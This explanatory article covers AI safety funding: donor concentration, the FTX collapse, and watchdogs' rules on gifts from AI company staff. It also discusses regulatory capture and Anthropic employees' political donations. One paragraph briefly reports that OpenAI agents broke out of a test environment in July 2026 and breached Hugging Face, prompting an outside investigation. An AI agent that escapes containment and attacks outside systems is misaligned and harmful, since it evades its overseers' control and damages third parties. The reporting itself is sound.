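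The assessors read each other's notes, argue and revise their numbers. Meanwhile, Tallinn rates the assessors the same way they rate the applicants. He states how much he values the first dollar each assessor directs, and the amount beyond which he sees no value in giving more. The algorithm then allocates his money $1,000 at a time, each time to the best remaining applicant of the assessor he currently values most.

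An applicant therefore needs one enthusiast more than general approval. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. The freedom assessors supplied $504,000 of that, the main group $12,000 and the fairness group nothing. A committee that looked for consensus might well have turned Encode down. The fund gives some weight to consensus through a simulated assessor whose values are the average of everyone's, but that assessor directed only about a tenth of the money.

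Tallinn still influences the decision, since he weights the assessors and could adjust the final amounts. The assessors and recipients also come from a small community. Two of the nine assessors who agreed to be named in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million in that round. Assessors have had to leave organizations with which they have a conflict of interest to others. The figures are consistent with that rule, since nearly all of MIRI's money came from the freedom assessors, while Bourgon and Soares sat in the main group.

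The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019 to $34.9 million in 2025 and $63.6 million in the main round of 2026, which had been estimated at $14 million to $28 million. Adding the totals for the years between, listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, brings the sum to about $210 million. Some of this is conditional on recipients raising matching money from others, so the amount paid will be lower if they fail.

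Funding jumped in 2026 because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. According to the fund's list of grants, Moskovitz provided about $29 million of the round. Tallinn's part, including some $9 million of matching pledges, was about $34 million, almost exactly what he provided the year before.

### When the donor collapses

In early 2022 Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the largest prospective donors in the field. The FTX Foundation opened a Future Fund to pay for work on threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI, and it committed well over $100 million within months. FTX went bankrupt that November, after customers found that the exchange could not return their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its commitments. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

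The collapse hurt recipients in two ways. Some had hired people or signed leases on the strength of grants that never arrived. Others had received their money and then had to give it back. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay the bankrupt estate about $26.8 million, the whole amount it had received from FTX that year. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Bankman-Fried was its best-known donor.)

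US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover gifts to charity because the donor receives nothing of equal value in return. If the donor was already insolvent or was trying to cheat creditors, the estate can recover gifts going back two years or more, even from a charity that knew nothing about either. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and in 2024 its estate sold shares for $884 million to repay customers, according to Fortune. The charities did not benefit from the investment because it had never been Bankman-Fried's to give.

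An Anthropic engineer owns her vested stock, so if the AI boom ended and Anthropic failed, the company's creditors would have no claim on shares she had earned lawfully and given away while she was solvent. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, made this point in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

But that deals only with the money that recipients had to return. An honest donor's unpaid pledge can still come to nothing if her shares fall by 90%, and a charity that has hired staff in expectation of the money will be in the same trouble as those that relied on a promise from FTX. The Future Fund's grantees depended on FTX, which was only one of many sources of funders' wealth, whereas money from Anthropic's founders, staff, matching programme and Public Benefit Fund all depends on one share price. A watchdog would be unwise to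 budget for the stock until donors transfer it.

### Most of the money from one couple

After FTX failed, the field relied even more on Moskovitz and Tuna. In late 2025, Forbes estimated their personal fortune at about $11 billion and their foundation's assets at roughly another $10 billion. They say they want to give nearly all of it away as fast as they can. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends almost all of their grants. The largest share so far has gone to global health, but AI has been catching up. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the organisation, projects about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026.

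The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, has estimates for the other funders. Its 2026 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund predates the latest round, so the table uses the fund's own figure.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
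| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

When the total includes half a dozen smaller funders, Coefficient's share was about 72% in 2025 and would be about 55% in 2026. These shares are rough, partly because funders give to one another and the digest counts some grants twice.

Coefficient Giving has itself asked other funders to join it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under the organization's old name, acknowledges that Coefficient and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that others could correct their blind spots. It gives one example of such an error, which is that Coefficient was slow to act on its own view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It also says that Good Ventures passes up some good grants, for example to conservative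 groups working on AI policy. Money from a Facebook co-founder does little for a Republican think tank's credibility in Washington.

Many recipients want any single source to provide less than half of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. For reasons like this, Coefficient estimates that it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best AI safety grant. Coefficient wants more donors to use its advice, so it has some reason to estimate generously. If the estimate is even roughly right, relying heavily on one foundation leaves worthwhile projects short of money because that foundation can't or won't support them, while it funds weaker ones.

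*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* goes further, treating the dominant funder as a single point of failure and citing FTX as a warning. The comparison is fair for reputation, since a scandal at Coefficient would affect hundreds of grantees. It's less fair for the money, because half of the couple's fortune is already in a foundation, where creditors would have trouble reaching it and the couple would have trouble taking it back if they changed their minds.

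People can also find it awkward to criticise a dominant funder. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its own main funder. It is mildly reassuring that Transformer published the accusation anyway, but readers will struggle to find well-informed people who don't take Coefficient's money to tell them whether it affects what others say about Coefficient.

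The new money may diversify the field less than the table suggests. Part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth is Moskovitz's money, although the fund's assessors, not Coefficient's staff, chose where it went. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Transformer points out that if Anthropic's employees take Coefficient's advice on everything, they will add money to the field but no new judgement about how to spend it.

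### Investing in the thing one fears

Tallinn and Moskovitz both bought shares in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn has said his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Critics often ask him why he would finance AI if he fears it, and he defended the policy in an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers.

Tallinn argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start without him, perhaps on better terms. He also pointed out that he gives more when he is richer, and argued that donations for AI safety matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to do best.

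That last reason would favour AI shares even over other investments with the same expected return. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary fund multiplies Tallinn's money by 2.25 either way. AI shares multiply it by 4 if progress is fast and halve it if progress is slow, which also averages 2.25. If each dollar counts triple when progress is fast, the ordinary fund averages 4.5 and the AI shares average 6.25, or 39% more.

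The calculation assumes that buying the shares doesn't make fast progress more likely, so it depends on Tallinn's claim that the founders could easily have replaced him. It also assumes that there will be time to spend the money well, and Tallinn is unsure about that. When a commenter on his 2024 overview asked about his plans, he replied that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

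Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, or personally taking part in something he thought would increase the risk of catastrophe. He also worried about a conflict of interest, which he described as "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

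Tallinn had offered Dai a more ambitious argument. Under functional decision theory, a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. One worried investor's money may be easy to replace, but if all worried investors invest for that reason, together they may finance a company that would otherwise have struggled. Tallinn accepted that his own policy could fairly be criticized on these grounds, and cited Dai's refusal as an example. Dai didn't adopt the argument. He doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, and said he had relied on more ordinary considerations.

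Those ordinary considerations apply even if Tallinn's money was easy to replace, which is his main defence. An investor can still lend a company his good name, and can still find it harder to think badly of a company he partly owns. Tallinn more or less granted the first point. He said that worries about signalling had made him hesitate at the time, and that having safety-minded investors to point to may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he wasn't sure. He also thinks its founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. If so, he and Moskovitz gave Anthropic something that a venture fund could not, and it is hard to say whether the world is safer for it. Tallinn himself doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

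Dai's reasons also leave much of Tallinn's case unanswered. They explain why one person might want to avoid complicity and bias, but they don't show that Anthropic would have grown more slowly without Tallinn, or that safety groups would have been better off without his profits. Someone who writes about AI for a living has more to lose from bias than someone who mostly provides funding.

There is some evidence that the stake hasn't softened Tallinn's giving. In the fund's 2026 round he gave about $1 million to PauseAI Global (separate from Elmore's American group), which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and would destroy much of the value of his shares if it succeeded. Moskovitz gave it another $480,000. We can't tell from either grant what the two men would have funded if they had never bought the shares, and both grants owed a lot to the assessors' enthusiasm. But shareholders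 who wanted to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to have approved them.

Moskovitz and Tuna dealt with the conflict differently, by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, when it was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna told Forbes that one aim was to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their philanthropy still has more money when Anthropic's value rises, and they would have to sell the stake to remove that interest too. If the nonprofit has kept the stake, it is probably worth several times as much after the listing, and a fall in Anthropic's price would leave less for every cause they support.

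### Outsiders with nothing to disclose

These donors show that people will pay for criticism of an industry they didn't build their careers in, and that some will continue after investing in it. That is encouraging for watchdogs, but it only partly applies to AI company employees. Tallinn risks some of the value of his shares when he funds PauseAI, but an employee who did the same could also lose a promotion, unvested stock or friendships with coworkers.

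An outside investor usually has no internal safety results to reveal and no first-hand knowledge of broken promises. Funding critics was therefore close to the most useful thing Tallinn or Moskovitz could do, and it can hardly have replaced testimony of their own. Their giving may have made it easier for other people to testify. Besides the grant to OAISIS, Tallinn and Moskovitz together committed about $294,000 in 2026 to Psst.org, which helps technology workers come forward with concerns.

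Of these donors, Musk comes closest to being an insider. He co-founded OpenAI, sat on its board and gave it money, and later attacked it in public and in court. By the time he sued, he owned a competitor, so it is hard to separate his conscience from his commercial interests. An engineer who still works at Anthropic, holds its stock and knows things the public doesn't would be a much better test of whether funding replaces speaking out, but until very recently hardly anyone in that position had enough money to fund a watchdog.

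## Which watchdogs take insiders' money, and does it change what they say?

Some AI company employees already fund scrutiny of their own industry, though few of their gifts are public. The clearest example is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that wants outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. Miles Brundage co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among its funders and says no donor provides a majority of its money.

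AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, out of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage told Kahn that the insiders who donated "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability, but he didn't name them or give the amounts. AVERI doesn't plan to audit companies itself, apart from some pilot projects, so these donors are funding standards and advocacy that may eventually help other auditors find problems the donors already know about.

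Encode, the advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says on its *Donate* page that it has received gifts from "rank-and-file employees at all of the frontier AI companies" and that these donors strongly want their own industry regulated. The page is a fundraising appeal, so its description of the donors may be a little flattering, but their gifts to Encode suggest that they do want some regulation.

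PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development, is also willing to accept donations from AI company staff. Much of the funding available to it is offered only if the donor's name is kept from the public. Donors might insist on this partly because they fear retaliation by an AI company, but that doesn't show that any insider has given.

A few donors are public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists gifts of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Two of the donors have worked at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 towards a new benchmark, and Girish Sastry gave $100,000 in December 2025 for research on robotics. Their gifts make up 0.6% of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives an amount, while Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million, so it would be hard to argue that the two men have much influence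 over Epoch.

### What watchdogs will and won't accept

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has tightened its limits on insiders' donations as insiders have grown richer. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, but wanted such gifts to make up less than half of METR's funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that its practice was usually much tighter and that it had turned down some donations. Today METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

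The words "at the direction of" matter because a DAF's sponsor is legally the donor of every grant from it. If METR refused only gifts *by* employees, an Anthropic engineer could recommend a grant from her DAF without breaking the rule. METR does accept money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, so an insider's money could reach it that way. But the fund's managers would have chosen METR, and the insider couldn't threaten to stop the grant if she disliked METR's next report.

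The rule cuts METR off from many of the people who understand its work best and can most easily afford to support it. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree, given what those companies pay.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and funds reporters, has a similar rule. It refuses contributions from companies that develop frontier AI and, for now, personal donations from their employees, according to Transformer, which it publishes. It also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000; without that limit, an insider could easily get around the ban. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through the donation platform Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Sam Bankman-Fried, according to an update to a Tarbell Center fundraising page (2025).

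Tarbell refuses the industry's money but has still been accused of bias, in its case toward AI's critics. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* examined its backers, who include Coefficient Giving, and the fellows it has placed at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Any donor who cares enough about AI to pay for journalism probably has a view that somebody can object to.

Other groups take companies' money but attach conditions. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It considers whether it will keep full editorial control, prefers projects it can publish, and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that the gains would come when its work matters most. Jaan Tallinn has defended much the same hedge for his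 own fortune. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), by contrast, bars staff from owning AI-related funds or individual stocks in companies they cover.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks evaluators should charge the companies whose models they test, as auditors do in older industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for market rates. It refuses payment that depends on the result and any separate grant from a company it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

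Under its *Governance* rules, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, refuses funding from for-profit organisations but accepts donations from individuals. It also reserves the right to refuse any funding it thinks might compromise its independence. Transformer found that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policies on conflicts of interest arising from donations by frontier company employees.

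| Group | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from AI company staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free access to models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses for now |
| Encode | Refuses | Accepts, except from executives |
| IAPS | Refuses | Accepts individual donors, with no separate rule for AI staff |
| AVERI | Has had offers of free access to models | Has accepted from non-executives |
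| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of revenue | No published rule |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for work | No separate rule on its funders page |

Encode does not take money from AI company executives, and AVERI describes its insider donors as non-executives. Excluding executives makes sense as a way to stop donors from using their position to punish or reward a watchdog, but it makes less sense as a guard against donors who want to protect the share price, because an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021 may own far more stock than an executive who joined last year. PauseAI UK comes closer to addressing that second concern by asking anyone who gives more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board decides whether to accept the money, and it returns the gift if the donor tries to steer its strategy.

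Matching creates a further problem because the matching shares come from Anthropic itself. A group that accepts gifts from staff but refuses corporate funding would have to turn down the match or decide that it doesn't count as corporate funding. For an early employee's gift, the match could be up to three-quarters of the total. Encode's and IAPS's published rules don't address matching.

### Would a donation disqualify a reviewer?

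Anthropic has its own reason to care where watchdogs get their money. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing regular reports on the risks its models pose and aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review them. Transformer reports that the February 2026 version explicitly required these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, acknowledged that many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might act as reviewers. Few organisations have the skills to check a frontier developer's reasoning about catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's staff fund most of them, the company may struggle to find a reviewer that meets its own condition.

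Whether a watchdog qualifies as independent depends on what counts as a financial interest. A nonprofit that receives Anthropic shares and keeps them clearly has one, since it gets richer when Anthropic does. If it sells the shares at once, or receives cash instead, it has no claim on the company. But it may still hope for another gift next year, and the size of that gift will depend on Anthropic's share price and on whether the donors still like the nonprofit's work. A strict definition would exclude this group too, while a loose one would allow a reviewer to get half its budget from Anthropic's staff and still qualify as independent.

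In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy again. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that chooses most of its board, can now request outside reviews and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. That makes it harder for Anthropic's managers to pick a friendly reviewer, and the trust could ask candidates who funds them. But some candidates might not know. A reviewer could honestly certify its independence even if most of its funding came from Anthropic stock donated anonymously through donor-advised funds.

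### How insiders' money could capture a watchdog

Some effective altruists argue that donations from AI company staff will weaken the watchdogs even if everyone involved is sincere. They see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to police it. They think it results from many reasonable decisions about where to work, what to research and whom to fund, without anyone having to plan it.

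The argument starts from the outlook that donors and watchdogs share. Effective altruists were among the first to take the risks of AI seriously. Some joined AI companies to make the technology safer, the companies became enormously valuable, and these employees' money is now going to organisations where their friends work. An employee also picks up her idea of what "AI safety" means from colleagues. To her this feels like learning, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether she has learned something or narrowed her views to fit her employer's.

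People can easily overstate how united these donors are. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic has thousands of employees, and some of the others disagree strongly with its policies. Proponents of the capture argument reply that it requires only rough agreement among donors, which a shared employer, shared advisers and a shared interest in one company's stock could well produce.

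Donors with this outlook would then favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic carrying on as it is. Transformer expects organisations that run evaluations for Anthropic's safety policy, or research how to make models behave as intended, to do well. It expects PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another industry critic, to get little. This step of the argument requires almost no assumptions, because donors to every cause prefer groups they agree with. The gifts to Encode show that the preference isn't absolute, because Encode campaigns for binding rules that an employee worried only about her shares would not fund.

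Holly Elmore accuses Coefficient Giving of this kind of selection, saying it turned down PauseAI US to serve Anthropic. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy. The only evidence she offers of the motive is the refusal and what she considers its poor justification.

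Several people replied with more ordinary explanations. One commenter suggested that the two sides disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it, how much useful safety work people can do inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Another pointed out that a funder might reject a group because it strongly opposes the group's aims or because the application fell just below its bar, and that outsiders can't tell which. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has rejected the broader suspicion without addressing Elmore's case. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

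Elmore's complaint is weak evidence about insiders' donations, since most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook. Her experience also counts against part of the capture argument, because PauseAI US survived after the field's dominant funder turned it away, and it can still criticize that funder in public. She answered the commenters by listing other funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thinks her group is healthier for having a mixture of them. PauseAI US had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and hoped to raise $1 million.

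Selection does more damage when watchdogs have no other funders to turn to. The $13 million that AVERI wanted for two years is about one five-thousandth of the $66 billion that Anthropic's employees could eventually direct, including the company's match. Even if those employees have only a modest interest in AI safety, their money could far exceed every other source of funding for small groups like AVERI.

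In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if the next such grants come from AI stock, a crash would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

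That is only true of some crashes. If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, there would be less to scrutinise, and a smaller budget might be about right. If they fell because of a serious accident or a collapse in public trust, watchdogs would lose money when people most wanted their help. This danger applies to insiders' sincere donations as much as to any attempt at influence. A watchdog could reduce it by selling donated shares promptly and holding reserves.

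Many watchdogs also have other supporters. METR's include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its mix of funders helps protect its independence. Governments could in principle replace private donors altogether, but Berger told Smith that public AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

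Finally, proponents argue that a group that depends on insiders' money loses the ability to publish findings that would hurt those insiders, and that this loss matters even if the group never needs to publish any. If a drug company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs, the arrangement is flawed even when the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because nobody can be confident that the institute would report a bad drug.

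In *You can just leave EA*, a former employee of the think tank Rethink Priorities recalls that pleasing Open Philanthropy was "a huge concern" there and affected even the writer's own thinking. Elmore also used to work at Rethink Priorities, so this may not be a second, independent complaint. The account is of a single dominant funder, which could tell staff directly what it wanted more easily than thousands of separate donors could. Conflict-of-interest rules such as Open Philanthropy's, which cover how its staff investigate and recommend grants, can't do much about a grantee's wish to please.

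A watchdog can protect its findings and keep its capacity to speak out by refusing insiders' money, as METR has. This does much less to protect the field as a whole. If METR stays small while groups that accept insiders' donations do most of the hiring, most of the field will still depend on insiders.

### Predictions for 2031

Lost capacity is hard to observe. A watchdog that never criticises Anthropic may be afraid of its donors, or may have found nothing worth criticising. To their credit, proponents of the capture argument have made predictions for the five years from March 2026:

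- Money derived from Anthropic's stock will grow to more than 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

They would accept they were wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and if watchdogs' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

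These predictions are useful but somewhat ambiguous. If 42% of the money came from Anthropic's stock and the other 58% from outside the industry, the first prediction would come true, but half of the condition for abandoning the theory would also be met. It is also unclear which money counts. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna hold Anthropic stock through a nonprofit, and if they sold it to pay for grants, the money would come from Anthropic's stock but not from anyone who works there.

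The larger problem is that all three predictions are about who gets money, so they would test whether insiders pick congenial groups but not whether insiders' money changes what any group says. Groups that call for a pause might grow slowly because most donors think a pause is a bad idea, and METR might because good researchers are scarce. To find out whether money changes what a recipient says, one would have to compare its public positions before and after the gifts.

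### What funders have done to recipients elsewhere

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) made roughly that comparison for American companies. Using data from 2003 to 2016, it matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on rules that the company had commented on. Recent grantees' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to what the company had written.

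The timing makes this better evidence than a simple correlation, because a nonprofit that had always shared a company's interests would have been just as likely to comment before the grant. But the study doesn't show that the grants changed anyone's mind. A company might find a group that already agrees with it and pay for the staff time to write a comment. Regulators would still hear the company's case from a group that seemed independent, and they might not know about the grant. In AI, the equivalent would be friendly groups speaking more often, which is easier to bring about than silencing hostile ones and harder to notice.

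Medicine has much more evidence, and it concerns findings rather than opinions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, we would expect about 80% of the manufacturer's studies to do so.

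The sponsored studies scored no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality, and were if anything better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. This suggests that sponsors get favorable findings mainly through choices that a quality checklist misses, such as which rival drug to compare with, which results to publish and how to describe them. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they expect to succeed, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

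AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which dangers to test for and which results count as alarming. A group could rigorously test a model's ability to help with biological weapons and never ask whether the developer should be training the next model. Readers would not discover that omission by checking the group's methods and published data, even if both were good.

A funder can also change which problems a group works on. In the 1910s and 1920s, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. It needed money, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation run mostly by white radicals and liberals, was willing to pay for a legal campaign that gave education a central place. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis draws on the two organisations' correspondence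 to argue that the Fund used its leverage to move the NAACP's agenda away from racial violence. She calls this process "movement capture".

The Garland Fund wanted racial equality, so the case shows that a funder can redirect a movement whose aims it shares. It is less clear how much the money changed. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP during the 1920s, sat on the Fund's board, so influence ran in both directions. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal law against lynching in the 1930s. The legal campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so it is hard to say that the NAACP chose badly. Anthropic employees who fund technical research at a group that used to work on regulation could shift its agenda in the same way, with the same good intentions.

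The sociologist Herbert Haines found that pressure from radicals can bring in money for moderates, which he called a positive "radical flank effect". His paper *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) traced the outside income of major civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. As militant groups became more prominent, foundations, corporations and other outside supporters gave more to moderate groups, while groups that turned radical lost support. The timing fits his explanation, but the moderates were also winning major victories in those years, and those victories alone could have attracted donors.

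If Haines is right, PauseAI could help AVERI raise money by making audits look like the reasonable alternative to a ban, even if PauseAI itself received nothing from insiders. The second prediction about AI watchdogs would then come true for a reason its proponents did not have in mind. Groups calling for binding limits would fall behind because they had made other groups' milder demands respectable. Whether that is good depends on whether milder demands are enough, which the two kinds of group disagree about.

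### Employees are not a company

The companies in *Hall of Mirrors* had a clear interest in each rule and could choose grantees with that in mind. AI company employees have no joint position on regulation, and no single person decides what they fund. If many of them give through DAFs, a watchdog may not know who its donors are. It would know only that people at Anthropic had given generously, and might guess that they would not want it to call for Anthropic to shut down.

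Their financial interest also varies enormously. If a critical report took 1% off Anthropic's share price, or 83 cents at the listing price, an employee with 10,000 shares would lose $8,300, which she might well accept for a report she believes in. A co-founder with nearly 240 million shares would lose almost $200 million, or about $40 million if he had already given away 80% of his stock. Rules that exclude executives therefore cover the people with the most extreme conflicts, although a rule based on shareholdings would be more accurate.

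Employees' gifts resemble corporate money more than they appear to, because the company's match would supply about 70% of what Anthropic's employees could direct. Anthropic doesn't choose the recipients, so it can't easily reward one watchdog and punish another. But a watchdog could come to rely on matched gifts, and the company it monitors controls the terms of the match.

The closest parallel to a drug company's hold over its researchers may be free access to models. METR uses significant amounts of it for evaluations, research and engineering. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for their models. A watchdog that loses a donor over a report can look for another, but an offended developer can withhold access that nobody else can provide, at least before a model's release. METR's refusal of employees' donations doesn't reduce that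 risk.

Nobody has repeated the *Hall of Mirrors* comparison for AI, and it would be nearly impossible now because it requires knowing when insiders' money reached each group and how much of the budget it made up. AVERI and Encode have disclosed that they receive such gifts, but not the amounts. They could publish the share of each year's income that comes from AI company staff without naming anyone, which would protect donors from retaliation and still let outsiders look for changes in what the groups say.

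## What do insiders' political donations pay for?

Most gifts to watchdogs are private, but anyone can look up who has given to a candidate for Congress. Transformer analysed federal filings up to the end of March 2026 and found 302 campaign donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. The median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 in total. The median single gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election.

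The average Anthropic donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors in a company of thousands. The three largest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, about a third of the total. At $7,000 per candidate, a donor would have to give to at least 21 candidates to reach $146,000.

The most money went to two state legislators running for Congress. Anthropic's employees gave $186,000 to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to be more open about safety. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work in areas related to AI safety.

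The filings behind these totals can be wrong or incomplete. One person is listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations despite having left for Anthropic in 2024, and people who gave less than $200 may not appear. Filings also don't record motives, and some donors may have supported Wiener for his housing bills, for which he is at least as well known in California as for his AI bills. Federal data also exclude state races. A dozen Anthropic employees gave about $470,000 to Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor of California, in the last weeks before the primary, according to a summary on FeedBagel. They gave an average of roughly $39,000 each, or eleven times the federal limit for one election.

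Transformer disclosed that employees of Coefficient Giving, its main funder, also donated to Bores and Wiener. That might affect how favourably it writes about such gifts, but readers can check its totals against the public filings.

By mid-October, employees had given $263,000 to Bores, $202,000 to Wiener and $192,000 to Manny Rutinel, a congressional candidate in Colorado, according to Transformer's election tracker. The tracker covers only candidates and groups involved in the political fight over AI, so its totals aren't comparable with the earlier $880,000.

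| Where Anthropic employees' money went | Donations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven candidates' campaigns | 255 | $780,000 |
| AnthroPAC, the company's own committee | 384 | $360,000 |
| Super PACs | 15 | $4.15 million |

Seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, made all 15 of the super PAC donations, which account for almost four-fifths of the money.

### Why a campaign would rather have the $3,500

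Transformer suggests that the much smaller sums given directly to campaigns could be AI safety's "secret weapon". It relies mainly on Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs and now runs an advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI. He says candidates want their campaigns fully funded before money goes to supportive super PACs. A super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs, and a stupid mistake may hurt the candidate. It also spends a significant part of its money on staff salaries.

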